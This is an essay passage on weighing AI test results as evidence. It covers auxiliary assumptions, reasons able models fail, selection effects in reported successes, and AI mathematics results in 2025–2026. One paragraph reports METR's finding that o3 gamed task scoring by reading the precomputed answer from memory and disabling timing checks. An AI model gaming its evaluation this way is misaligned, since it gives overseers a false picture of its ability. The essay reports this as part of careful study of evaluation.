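Dorling found that the more probable belief doesn't always survive a failed prediction. Starting with 0.60 for Newton's theory and 0.90 for the auxiliary, he got 0.56 and 0.07, so the auxiliary lost nearly all its probability even though it had started higher. Newton's theory lost little because almost every other serious theory of gravity also failed to predict the moon's acceleration. Dorling gave only about 2% of the rivals' share of probability to theories that could explain it, so the observation hardly favoured the rivals over Newton's theory. He contrasted this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Plenty of other theories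 implied that living standards would rise, so when they rose, Marx's theory became much less probable, whatever excuses his followers made.

A failed AI test is more like the Marx case than the Newton case, because the rival hypothesis, that the model can't do the task, predicts failure very well. In the example above, the probability of failure, averaged over fair and unfair tests, is 0.92 for a model that lacks the ability and 0.31 for one that has it. A believer who blames the prompt may be right, but unlike the astronomers, she can't keep her old confidence. She can ignore a failure completely only if any model would have failed, able or not, as on a puzzle that has no solution.

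Michael Strevens proposed a simpler formula in 2001. He treated the observation as though it did nothing except show that H and A are not both true. If the two are independent, the new probability of H is then

P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A)).

For the example this gives 0.8 × 0.4/0.52, or 0.62, close to the 0.57 of the full calculation. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that the simplification is much stronger than it looks. The formula ignores how often an able model fails an unfair test. If that happened only one time in five instead of seven in ten, belief in the ability would fall to 0.32 under the full calculation, but the shortcut would still give 0.62. A good excuse has to make the failure probable, so the mere possibility of a defect in the test is a poor one.

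The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects this approach entirely. Her paper *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* argues that it fails to settle which hypothesis deserves the blame, although scientists often do settle this by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. She is right that the answer depends on the numbers a reader puts in. The 60% chance that the test was fair was arbitrary, and replacing it with 95% more than halved the final belief in the ability. But the calculation also shows how much a reader would gain from finding out whether the test was fair, and researchers have found several ways in which tests of language models can be unfair.

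### Why an able system may fail

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that a test can measure a trait well in people and badly in another kind of subject. Its example is a written intelligence test given to a dog. The dog would probably score zero, at least partly because it cannot read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that people often assume a language model that fails a test of some competence must lack that competence. They call this mistake auxiliary oversight. Psychologists know that someone can perform well without being competent, and can be competent but perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf think that people who study language models remember the first possibility but neglect the second, perhaps because they are trying hard not to credit machines with human qualities.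 The paper describes three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent model fail.

One possible explanation for a failure is that the task also demands something unrelated to the ability being tested. In an experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe, Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to English grammar. They asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities that the models gave to the sentences themselves. The two methods gave different results, and the second often gave better ones. Like many native speakers, a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

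Comparisons between people and machines go wrong when only one side faces an extra demand. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When he gave the models a prompt containing a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The gap in the original experiment was therefore partly due to the difference in preparation.

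A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that a language model could match or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABD, what should MNO change to?", where the answer is MNP. Lewis and Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet and told the models the new order, so that the letter after C might be, say, T. The models did much worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly, and reported that a model that could write and run code solved the altered puzzles too.

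Both sides agree on the scores but disagree about whether counting along a list is part of reasoning by analogy or only something this test happens to require. Millière and Rathkopf note that people also have to keep track of positions, but can glance back at the list, which makes this easier. They propose that a demand counts as auxiliary if the cause of the failure lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. That standard is reasonable, but applying it requires looking inside the model, which people who argue from a screenshot have not done.

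A second obstacle is limited computation. Someone who cannot multiply two large numbers mentally may do it easily with pen and paper, and the text a language model writes before answering works like the paper. A model that must answer at once can do only a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, and theoretical work cited by Millière and Rathkopf shows that this is too little for many problems that need a sequence of steps. Models do much better when they can write out intermediate steps, and better still on hard mathematics and science questions when they are allowed to write more of them.

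The same model can answer the same question differently depending on how much computation it does first, even if it writes out no reasoning. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat the same internal calculation many times before it answers. In one question, somebody made lamps by putting glow sticks into jars, then had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of calculation, the model's top answer was the jars, and after more rounds it was the glow sticks. A reader who saw only the early answer could easily have used it as an example of a machine without common sense.

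The strawberry miscount probably belongs here as well as among the task demands. Many people attribute it to tokens, the chunks of several letters in which a model reads text. Tokens don't seem to be the only cause, because in the exchange on Language Log ChatGPT still answered two after the user spelled the word out, which should have fixed the error. Xu and Ma tested the common explanations, including tokenisation, and concluded that none of them makes the failure inevitable. The most reliable fix they found was to have the model reason before answering. The miscount is therefore quite good evidence about what a model does when asked for a quick answer, but poor evidence about what it can do with time to reason.

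The third obstacle is interference, in which a model has learned a good method but another process gets in its way. The evidence comes from small networks trained to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Nanda and colleagues found that such a network can keep making mistakes on new sums after it has learned a general method, because it also relies on answers it memorised earlier. With further training, both the memorised answers and the mistakes disappear. Zhong and colleagues found that a trained network can contain several methods at once, which may obstruct one another. These experiments show that interference happens, but how often it explains the failures of a large chatbot is still a guess.

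### Failures that shrink when the test changes

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. The researchers gave models increasingly large puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Giving them the method in the prompt didn't help much.

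Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a short paper that listed the AI model Claude Opus as first author. He argued that the models had run out of space, since a full list of moves for the larger puzzles exceeds their maximum answer length. He also found that some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution, and that the Apple researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one. When he asked the models for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves, they wrote it.

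The complaint about the river puzzle is decisive for the versions it covers, because even a capable model would have failed them. The complaint about output space works only for the largest towers. If each move takes about ten tokens, 15 disks need over 300,000 tokens, several times the experiment's limit of 64,000, but 10 disks need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing there. A small error rate is a better explanation. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right will finish 8 disks without a mistake 77% of the time and 10 disks 36% of the time, and will practically never finish 15. Its accuracy would drop sharply even though it reasoned the same way on every puzzle. The result is still bad news for anyone who wants a model to carry out thousands of steps unaided, but the paper's title makes a different claim.

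The effect of a *test setup* (the prompt, tools, time and token budget, and surrounding software) is usually hard to measure, because people seldom run the same model with more than one. ARC Prize did so in September 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two setups on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals a system has to discover by exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The score was 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that figure.

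In November a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached the perfect score only with the adapter. Together with GPT-6's scores on the same two setups, these results separate the effect of the model from that of the setup fairly well. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6. Switching to the adapted setup raised the score by 37.2 points for GPT-6 and 29.7 for GPT-6.2.

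The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting only the harness, the software around the model. Software that passes information to and from a model can't solve the puzzles by itself unless somebody has built the solutions into it, so the score reflects the model and the software together. The adapted score is better evidence of capability, while the standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, which would otherwise each be tested with their own software.

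### Why a system without the ability may succeed

Treating a success as evidence of capability also assumes that the model did not already have the answer, that no person did the hard part, that the demonstration shows what really happened, and that tricks could not fool the grading. If any of these assumptions is false, the system looks better than it is.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Bloom's site described a problem as open if he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems.

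GPT-5's search was still useful, since the person who kept the list had missed the papers it found. The case was good evidence that GPT-5 could search mathematical literature, but almost no evidence that it could settle open problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the following month with Weil among its authors, separates the two abilities, with one chapter on what GPT-5 found by searching the literature, including work on Erdős problems, and another on new results.

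A success is weaker evidence of ability if the model may have seen a published solution, and invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is able to solve open problems of a certain kind. If it is able, it has a 60% chance of solving a given problem from scratch and a 95% chance if a solution has been published. If it is unable, it has a 1% chance from scratch and an 80% chance with a published solution. A correct solution should raise her belief that the model is able to 94% if she is certain that none had been published, to 76% if she thinks there is a 5% chance that one had, and to only 32% if she thinks there is a 50% chance. The 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture is far less open to this doubt, because most experts had believed the conjecture and an earlier published disproof would have been famous.

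The worry about published answers also applies to *contamination*, the presence of a test's answers, or close variants, in a model's training data. Contamination can affect whole benchmarks as well as single questions, but a careful tester can often rule it out for a single question. In one experiment in the paper, Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on optimisation and asked it to improve the main theorem. The theorem gives a range of step sizes for which a standard algorithm's progress follows a smoothly flattening curve. The first version proved this for steps up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function can bend, and the second version reached the best possible value, 1.75/L. GPT-5 Pro proved it up to 1.5/L.

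Bubeck had chosen a paper too recent to be in the training data, and he read the model's reasoning to make sure that it had not searched the web. The proof also differed from the one in the paper's second version. A model that had copied the answer would presumably have reached 1.75/L, so falling short of it is mild evidence that the model did not copy. He also said that this was the first paper he had tried, which matters because a success picked from many unreported attempts would be weaker evidence.

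Human help is harder to measure. In the same paper, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. He had recently found them himself, in work the model had no access to. After five minutes, it wrongly answered that there were none of interest. Lupsasca opened a new conversation and first asked about the simpler equation for flat space, which it solved in ten minutes. He then repeated his original question word for word, and after 18 minutes it gave the full answer.

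Lupsasca concluded that the warm-up mattered, and his experience is a good example of an able model failing for lack of preparation. But he already knew the answer, so he could tell that the first reply was wrong and which easier problem had the same structure. A physicist without that knowledge might have believed the first reply and stopped. GPT-5 Pro might also have sometimes succeeded on a fresh attempt without any warm-up, and one failure and one success can't separate the effect of the warm-up from luck. Bubeck and colleagues warn that results may depend on fine details of the prompts and can be hard to reproduce.

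Some demonstrations mislead because their makers staged or edited them. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to watch a person drawing and playing games and to talk about what it saw without delay. Google later confirmed that it had used still images and written prompts, and a note in the video said that the company had shortened the replies. Gemini did produce answers to those images, so the video was some evidence that it could recognise pictures, but not that it could hold a live conversation. An engineer who helped make Tesla's 2016 video of a car driving itself testified in 2022 that the car had followed a route mapped in advance, which Tesla's production cars could not do at the time. The engineer also said that a car had hit a fence during filming, which viewers could not have learned from the video.

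A system can also score well by cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had done this repeatedly. In one task, o3 was supposed to make part of a program run faster. Instead it searched the running program's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing mechanism. METR found such cheating in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a broader set. It suspected that the difference arose because the research tasks let the model see exactly how the scoring worked. A high score obtained by cheating shows considerable skill at exploiting the scoring, but not at the task being tested.

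Sceptics sometimes treat any difference from human strategy as proof that a model lacks real competence, a mistake Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. In their example, a model that looks up every sum in a table of memorised answers can't add, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table, but a model that has learned a general method can add, even if no person would do it that way. A tester can therefore assess an odd-looking success by checking whether the model's method also works on new cases.

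### Can auxiliary assumptions excuse anything?

Somebody who wants to protect a belief about AI can always find an assumption to blame, as when an enthusiast puts every failure down to a bad prompt or a sceptic puts every success down to the training data. Quine's argument appears to allow this. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists usually regard protecting beliefs this way as a flaw in human reasoning, but that it can also lead to discoveries, as it did with Neptune.

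The Bayesian calculation already accounts for the possibility that a test was unfair. In the example of the 80% chance of ability and the 60% chance of a fair test, one failure lowers belief in the ability to 57%. If the model then fails two more tests, each with an independent 60% chance of being fair, belief falls to 13%. The enthusiast would have to believe that all three tests were unfair, which becomes less likely with each failure. Repeating the same test is less informative. Three failures on it lower belief only to 41%, because one defect in that test could explain all of them.

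A quicker way is to change the suspect assumption, keep everything else the same, and see whether the result changes. If the reader thinks the prompt was unclear, she can write a clear one and try again. Suppose she is certain the new test is fair, and that an able model passes it 95% of the time and an unable one 10% of the time. A pass then raises her belief that the model has the ability from 57% to 93%, and another failure lowers it to 7%. Because she can run the same model twice with one part of the test replaced, she can check that part separately, which Duhem's physicist could not do with the parts of his theory.

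*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., July 2025) retested models on Apple's puzzles after replacing the two assumptions that Lawsen had attacked. It restricted the river crossing to versions with a solution, and models solved some with more than a hundred pairs of people. For the Tower of Hanoi, it let models answer a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer no longer mattered, but they still had trouble at around eight disks. Lawsen's objection was therefore right about the river crossing and largely wrong about the Tower of Hanoi. The original results and the argument about them were not enough to show this.

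The method works for successes too. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see him. Hans did well only when the questioner knew the answer and was visible, because he was responding to small movements that people made without noticing. The equivalent checks for an AI system are to use a problem written after its training ended, run it without web access, have an operator who doesn't know the answer, and keep the scoring software out of its reach.

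A retest can also go wrong. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, both versions of the test need several runs, and Lupsasca's black hole question didn't get them. If the new prompt contains part of the answer, a success may come from the hint rather than the model's ability. If somebody rewrites a prompt thirty times until it works, the success is evidence of capability but little evidence of reliability.

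Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes that work together. More room to reason won't help a model if the prompt demands a one-word answer, and a better prompt will help little without that room, so a tester who tries each change separately might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Changing two things at once can lead a tester to credit only one of them. An October 2026 EconoTimes article on GPT-6 Astra's two scores lists the standard run at maximum reasoning effort and the adapted run at high. The 37-point difference may therefore not be the exact effect of the software, although the lower effort setting is unlikely to have helped.

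Whether it is legitimate to explain away a result also depends on whether the explanation predicts anything new, a condition central to the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of science. "The prompt was bad" predicts that the model will pass with a better prompt, and "it memorised the answer" predicts that it will fail on a fresh variant. After ChatGPT correctly counted the r's in "strawberry", users tested the second prediction by asking about "cranberry", and the wrong answers they got supported the memorisation explanation.

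## How the choice of reported cases changes what they show

A screenshot can be genuine and come from a fair test, yet still be poor evidence of how often a system fails. It shows that somebody found a failure and thought it worth sharing, which is almost bound to happen when enough people ask questions, even if failures are very rare. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when people or chance pick the cases we see in a way related to their outcome. It affects successes as much as failures, and in simple cases we can calculate its size.

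### A failure that somebody went looking for

Suppose a chatbot fails on a fraction p of prompts of a certain kind. As in the rule of three, it gets n independent prompts in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose one claim is that the chatbot fails once in 1,000 prompts, and another is that it fails once in 10,000. If somebody tries one random prompt and the chatbot fails, that failure is ten times as probable under the first claim, so the likelihood ratio is 10. If somebody tries many prompts and posts any failure they find, the ratio is lower.

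| Prompts tried | Chance of finding a failure if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 |

The same failure should change a reader's beliefs by different amounts depending on how many prompts were tried to find it. A reader who began at even odds should be 91% sure of the higher failure rate if the failure came from one random prompt, 61% sure if it was picked from the results of 10,000 prompts, and no surer than before if it was picked from 100,000.

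The reader usually has to guess n, the number of prompts whose failures would have reached her. The person who posted the picture may not know it either. He may have typed one innocent question and got a silly answer, but if 10,000 other people typed similar questions that week and would have posted any silly answer they got, n is about 10,000.

Knowing the rest of the record can reverse the conclusion, as in Kaur's example of 520 prompts. Finding exactly one failure in the search of 10,000 prompts would favour the lower failure rate by about 800 to 1.

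People also choose what to post. Suppose a chatbot answers 99% of questions correctly, and its users post one in every 100 of its failures and one in every 100,000 of its correct answers. Failures will make up about 91% of the posts about it. If the chatbot failed on only one question in 1,000 and users posted at the same rates, failures would still make up about half the posts.

A failure found by deliberate search still shows that such a failure is possible. But it doesn't show how often such failures happen, which is what most people infer from a screenshot.

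### The best of many attempts

The same formula applies to successes, with p as the chance of success on each attempt. For scores, the best result tends to rise with the number of systems tested, even if all of them are equally good. If their scores differ only through random error with a bell-shaped distribution, the best of ten will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the true level, the best of 27 will be 2.0 above it, and the best of 100 will be 2.5 above it.

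*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) describes a real example from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranked models by showing visitors two anonymous answers and asking which they preferred. The site let some companies privately test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only the score they liked. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models. If those variants had been equally good, and each score had a random error of ten points, the highest score would have overstated its model's quality by about 20 points.

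The variants were probably not equally good, though, and choosing the best of them is ordinary engineering. Suppose their true quality also varied by ten points. The winner would then appear about 28 points better than the average variant but really be about 14 points better, so half its lead would be luck. Meta would have been right to release that variant, but comparing its score with that of a rival who entered one model once would be unfair. A second round of voting on the winner alone would remove the luck, because the new errors would be independent of the choice.

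### Questions chosen because models failed them

Some tests have the opposite bias. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of 2,500 hard academic questions, was drawn from a much larger pool. Its makers tried candidate questions on leading models and threw out those the models could answer. Leading models scored below 10% when the exam was released, and its makers acknowledged that this was partly because of the filter.

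An exam made only of questions a model has failed can greatly understate its ability in the subject. Suppose that, out of 100 candidate questions, a model always gets 60 right, gets ten right half the time, and never gets the other 30. Its average is 65%. If it tries each question once and only the ones it fails are kept, the exam will contain, on average, the 30 impossible questions and five of the uncertain ones. When the model takes this exam, it will get an average of 2.5 of the 35 questions right, or about 7%. That is a correct score on the exam, but as an estimate of the model's level in the subject it is 58 points too low.

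A different model with the same 65% average, whose mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, would score 65% on the filtered exam. Real models share many of their mistakes, so a new model will score somewhere between the first model's score and 65%. It will still seem much more capable than the model the makers used as a filter, even if it is no better. The filtering therefore causes both the low first scores on such a test and part of the early rise. Comparisons between models that all came out after the filtering are more reliable, although a model that resembles the ones used as filters will still be at a disadvantage.

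A problem stays on a list of unsolved mathematical problems only until someone solves it. When AI systems solve the easier ones, the remaining list is harder, so the same system would have a lower success rate on it a month later.

### The record in mathematics

In a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao said of AI results, "Successes are announced and failures are not." *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes him and adds that announced solutions are a numerator without a denominator. Several denominators exist for 2026, but they count different things.

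In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, early in the year, Tao said that in systematic studies an AI tool had a success rate of perhaps 1% or 2% on any given problem, but that companies could pay to run it at scale and "you just pick the winners". By then AI had helped to solve about fifty of the roughly 1,100 Erdős problems on Thomas Bloom's website, and about 600 remained. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on all of the problems at once. At a success rate of 1.5%, a sweep of 600 problems would yield about nine solutions, and the chance of getting none is about one in 9,000. A company can therefore announce several solved problems even if its system fails on nearly all the problems it tries.

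Tao's rate applies to the tools of that winter and to a list of problems that vary widely in difficulty. Almost all of the fifty solved problems had practically no literature on them. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually.

One of the sweeps used Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model. Google ran it on 700 Erdős problems marked as open and reported in early 2026 that it had addressed 13. For eight of the 13, Aletheia had found an already published solution. According to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, it solved four open problems autonomously.

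This one study gives several success rates. Thirteen out of 700 is 1.9%, and four out of 700 is 0.6%. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on turning research mathematics into machine-checked proofs, reports that 6.5% of the 200 candidate solutions that graders marked correct or incorrect were "meaningfully correct". That is also 13 solutions, but the denominator leaves out every problem for which no candidate reached the graders. The 6.5% rate measures how far to trust a solution that the system puts forward, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to read its solutions.

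Jiang, Liang and colleagues, including Tao, warn in their survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) against treating 13 out of 700 as a rate of proving things, because it mixes new proofs with solutions found in the literature. The 700 is also uncertain, because "open" on Bloom's site means only that he knows of no solution. Bubeck and colleagues report that 685 of the 1,105 problems were marked open on 31 October 2025. Some of these had already been solved, and nobody knows how many, so Aletheia's success rate on unsolved problems rests on a small number of successes and an uncertain number of attempts.

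Tsoukalas and colleagues reported another sweep in 2026. They ran an agent that writes proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into Lean by then. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so their correctness is not in doubt. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 include separate parts of single problems and variants of differing strength. The nine resolved statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously settled four. The set of 353 also depended on which problems the volunteers had found convenient to translate, so the percentage cannot be assumed to hold for Erdős problems in general.

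OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 with a model it had tried on a collection of problems. The size of that collection matters for estimating how often the model succeeds, but not for judging how hard this problem was. OpenAI quotes the combinatorialist Noga Alon, who thought it fair to say that "every mathematician working in Combinatorial Geometry thought about this problem". Adamczewski and Bloom describe many of the Erdős problems solved by AI as obscure and their solutions as straightforward, but they put this one in a small group of famous exceptions.

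Even among famous problems, those solved first are likely to be the ones with a short solution nobody had noticed, so a solved problem was probably somewhat easier than its reputation. Anthropic reported within days that its own model, Claude Mythos, had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, which suggests that OpenAI's model was not merely lucky and that the problem was within reach of that generation of systems.

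On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find all ten at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who took this to be the cost of each, remarked that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI had spent that much on without solving them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that attempts on other major problems had failed, but did not say how many. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* made the same complaint about costs.

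Ten successes could come from 20 attempts or from 2,000, a success rate of 50% or 0.5%. A mathematician deciding whether to give the model her own problem would need to know which.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, introduced a test designed to supply what the August announcement lacked. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site, looking for the hardest and most interesting. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and had to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean.

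GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 open problems, or 3%. The other four models, two earlier ones from OpenAI and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, resolved none. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. If Epoch AI had published only those two proofs, readers would have learned that two important open problems were resolved for $465, but not that the whole run cost roughly $20,000. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same correction to the $2,000 figure in its August announcement.

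A budget rule fixed in advance also excluded a success. In the same run, GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated its spending at an older model's prices and allowed it nearly twice the intended budget. The disproof cost $405 at the real prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score and reported it separately.

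They then made many more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and varying software, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The number of conjectures it had resolved at least once rose from two to five. Adamczewski and Bloom say nobody should read this best-of-N figure as a benchmark score.

The results for each problem are more informative than the total. GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture in six of six attempts and another in four of four. It resolved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three each. On 56 of the remaining conjectures, it made 172 completed attempts and resolved none. If every attempt had an equal 3% chance of success, those 172 attempts would have produced about five solutions, and the chance of getting none would be below 1%. The model's chance of success therefore varies between problems, and it is probably close to zero on most of those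 it never resolved. Someone who wants more successes to report would do better to try new problems than to retry the old ones.

The sample is small, so a score of two out of 68 is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and a score of zero with any rate up to about 4%. Without the repeats, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the other four models would therefore be weak evidence. The test also understates mathematical ability whenever a model finds an argument but cannot write it out in Lean, perhaps because Lean's library lacks some standard result. Bloom picked the problems for difficulty and, he says, according to personal taste. Seven of them concern one of his favourite subjects, sets of integers in which all the sums of pairs differ.

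In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model and this time said how many problems it had given the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that there were about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of results. The success rate would be about 9% if each group counts as one success. Liu notes that about half the manuscripts were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI withdrew three for a sign error and revised fourteen. Even if half of the groups failed, the rate would be nearly 5%.

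Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so repeated tries probably didn't inflate the rate by much. The rate is still hard to compare with Tao's 1% or 2%, because the model was much newer and OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems itself. A longer list may have contained easier problems or harder ones.

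A study that drew its problems at random shows how much the choice of cases matters. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 200 conjectures from a collection taken from recent mathematics preprints. They ran up to three OpenAI models on each, starting with the cheapest and moving to the next only if the conjecture remained unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, covering 62.5% of the sample, and 84% of these passed a check by another copy of the model. The median cost of each pass was between 41 cents and $1.71.

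No expert checked the answers, and a number of the counterexamples worked only because the conjecture left out a condition, apparently by oversight. One was the trivial group, which has a single element. Of the counterexamples that passed the check in the first two passes, about 60% were objects that a specialist would routinely try. But the study does measure how current models perform on the conjectures that working mathematicians write down in an ordinary month, which the lists of famous problems leave out. The models often have an answer to these for a few dollars.

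The highest success rate comes from a sample that authors selected themselves. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics preprints posted between March and August 2026. Among those whose authors disclosed substantial use of AI, it found 717 records of named open problems, and the preprints described 71% of the problems as fully resolved. Mathematicians seldom write papers about failed attempts with a chatbot, so the 71% describes only the attempts that people write up. It is compatible with a 3% success rate on Bloom's list, or with a much higher or lower one.

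### A target named in advance

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Liu describes the proof as a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note.

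An enthusiast can argue that this success wasn't cherry-picked, because the Riemann hypothesis was recognized as important long before Claude solved it. David Hilbert put it on his list of great problems in 1900, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. By contrast, when a company runs a model on 4,000 problems and publishes the ones the model solved, nobody can be sure those problems would have seemed important beforehand.

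That is a good argument, but its strength depends on how many other problems people had named as targets. One hypothesis might give AI a 10% chance of settling any given famous problem in 2026, and another a 1% chance. If the Riemann hypothesis had been the only famous problem, the proof would favour the first hypothesis by 10 to 1. But six of the seven Clay problems were still open at the start of 2026, all except the Poincaré conjecture. With six targets, the chance of at least one success is 47% under the first hypothesis and 5.9% under the second, so the ratio falls to 8 to 1. It falls to 3.7 to 1 with 30 targets and 1.6 to 1 with 100.

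The six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems are too short a list of the problems whose solution would have been equally striking. A proof of the twin prime conjecture or of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, would also have made headlines, though the Clay Institute never offered a prize for either. Thirty seems a fairer guess than six, but someone who would have been equally amazed by any of a hundred problems should use a hundred. Naming a target in advance therefore reduces the selection effect without removing it, since there are far fewer famous problems than the thousands on which companies try their models.

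One success also gives little information about the success rate. Using the formula for the beta distribution given earlier, one success in six gives an estimate of 2/8, or 25%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 58%. One success in 30 gives about 6%. Both estimates assume that AI systems seriously attempted all the other problems and failed. Problems that nobody tried do not belong in the denominator, and leaving them out raises the estimate.

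The number of successes is also uncertain. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof, heavily assisted by AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, which would settle another of the Clay problems. They had not released the numerical part of the argument when Liu wrote. Counting it would make two successes in six and raise the estimate from 25% to 38%. That difference is small compared with the width of the interval, as one should expect when the estimate depends on a single event.

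TechSpot reported that in October OpenAI had announced advances related to three of the five Clay problems that it then counted as open, including the Riemann hypothesis. A tally of solved and unsolved problems leaves out these near misses, although the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis was decent evidence that a full proof was closer than people thought. It also shows that at least two companies had been working on the problem, so the November proof was the best result of several efforts, and the denominator should include more than Anthropic's attempts.

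These complications hardly matter for the claim that AI can contribute to mathematics at the highest level. However many problems a company tries, a system that cannot reason will not find a valid proof 17 million lines long by chance. The likelihood ratio for that claim is enormous whether the company tried six problems or 10,000. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the proof shows what the two could do together but not what Claude would have done alone. Even so, anyone who still thought in December 2026 that AI could only rearrange known answers could not dismiss the proof just by saying that the company had chosen a success to report.

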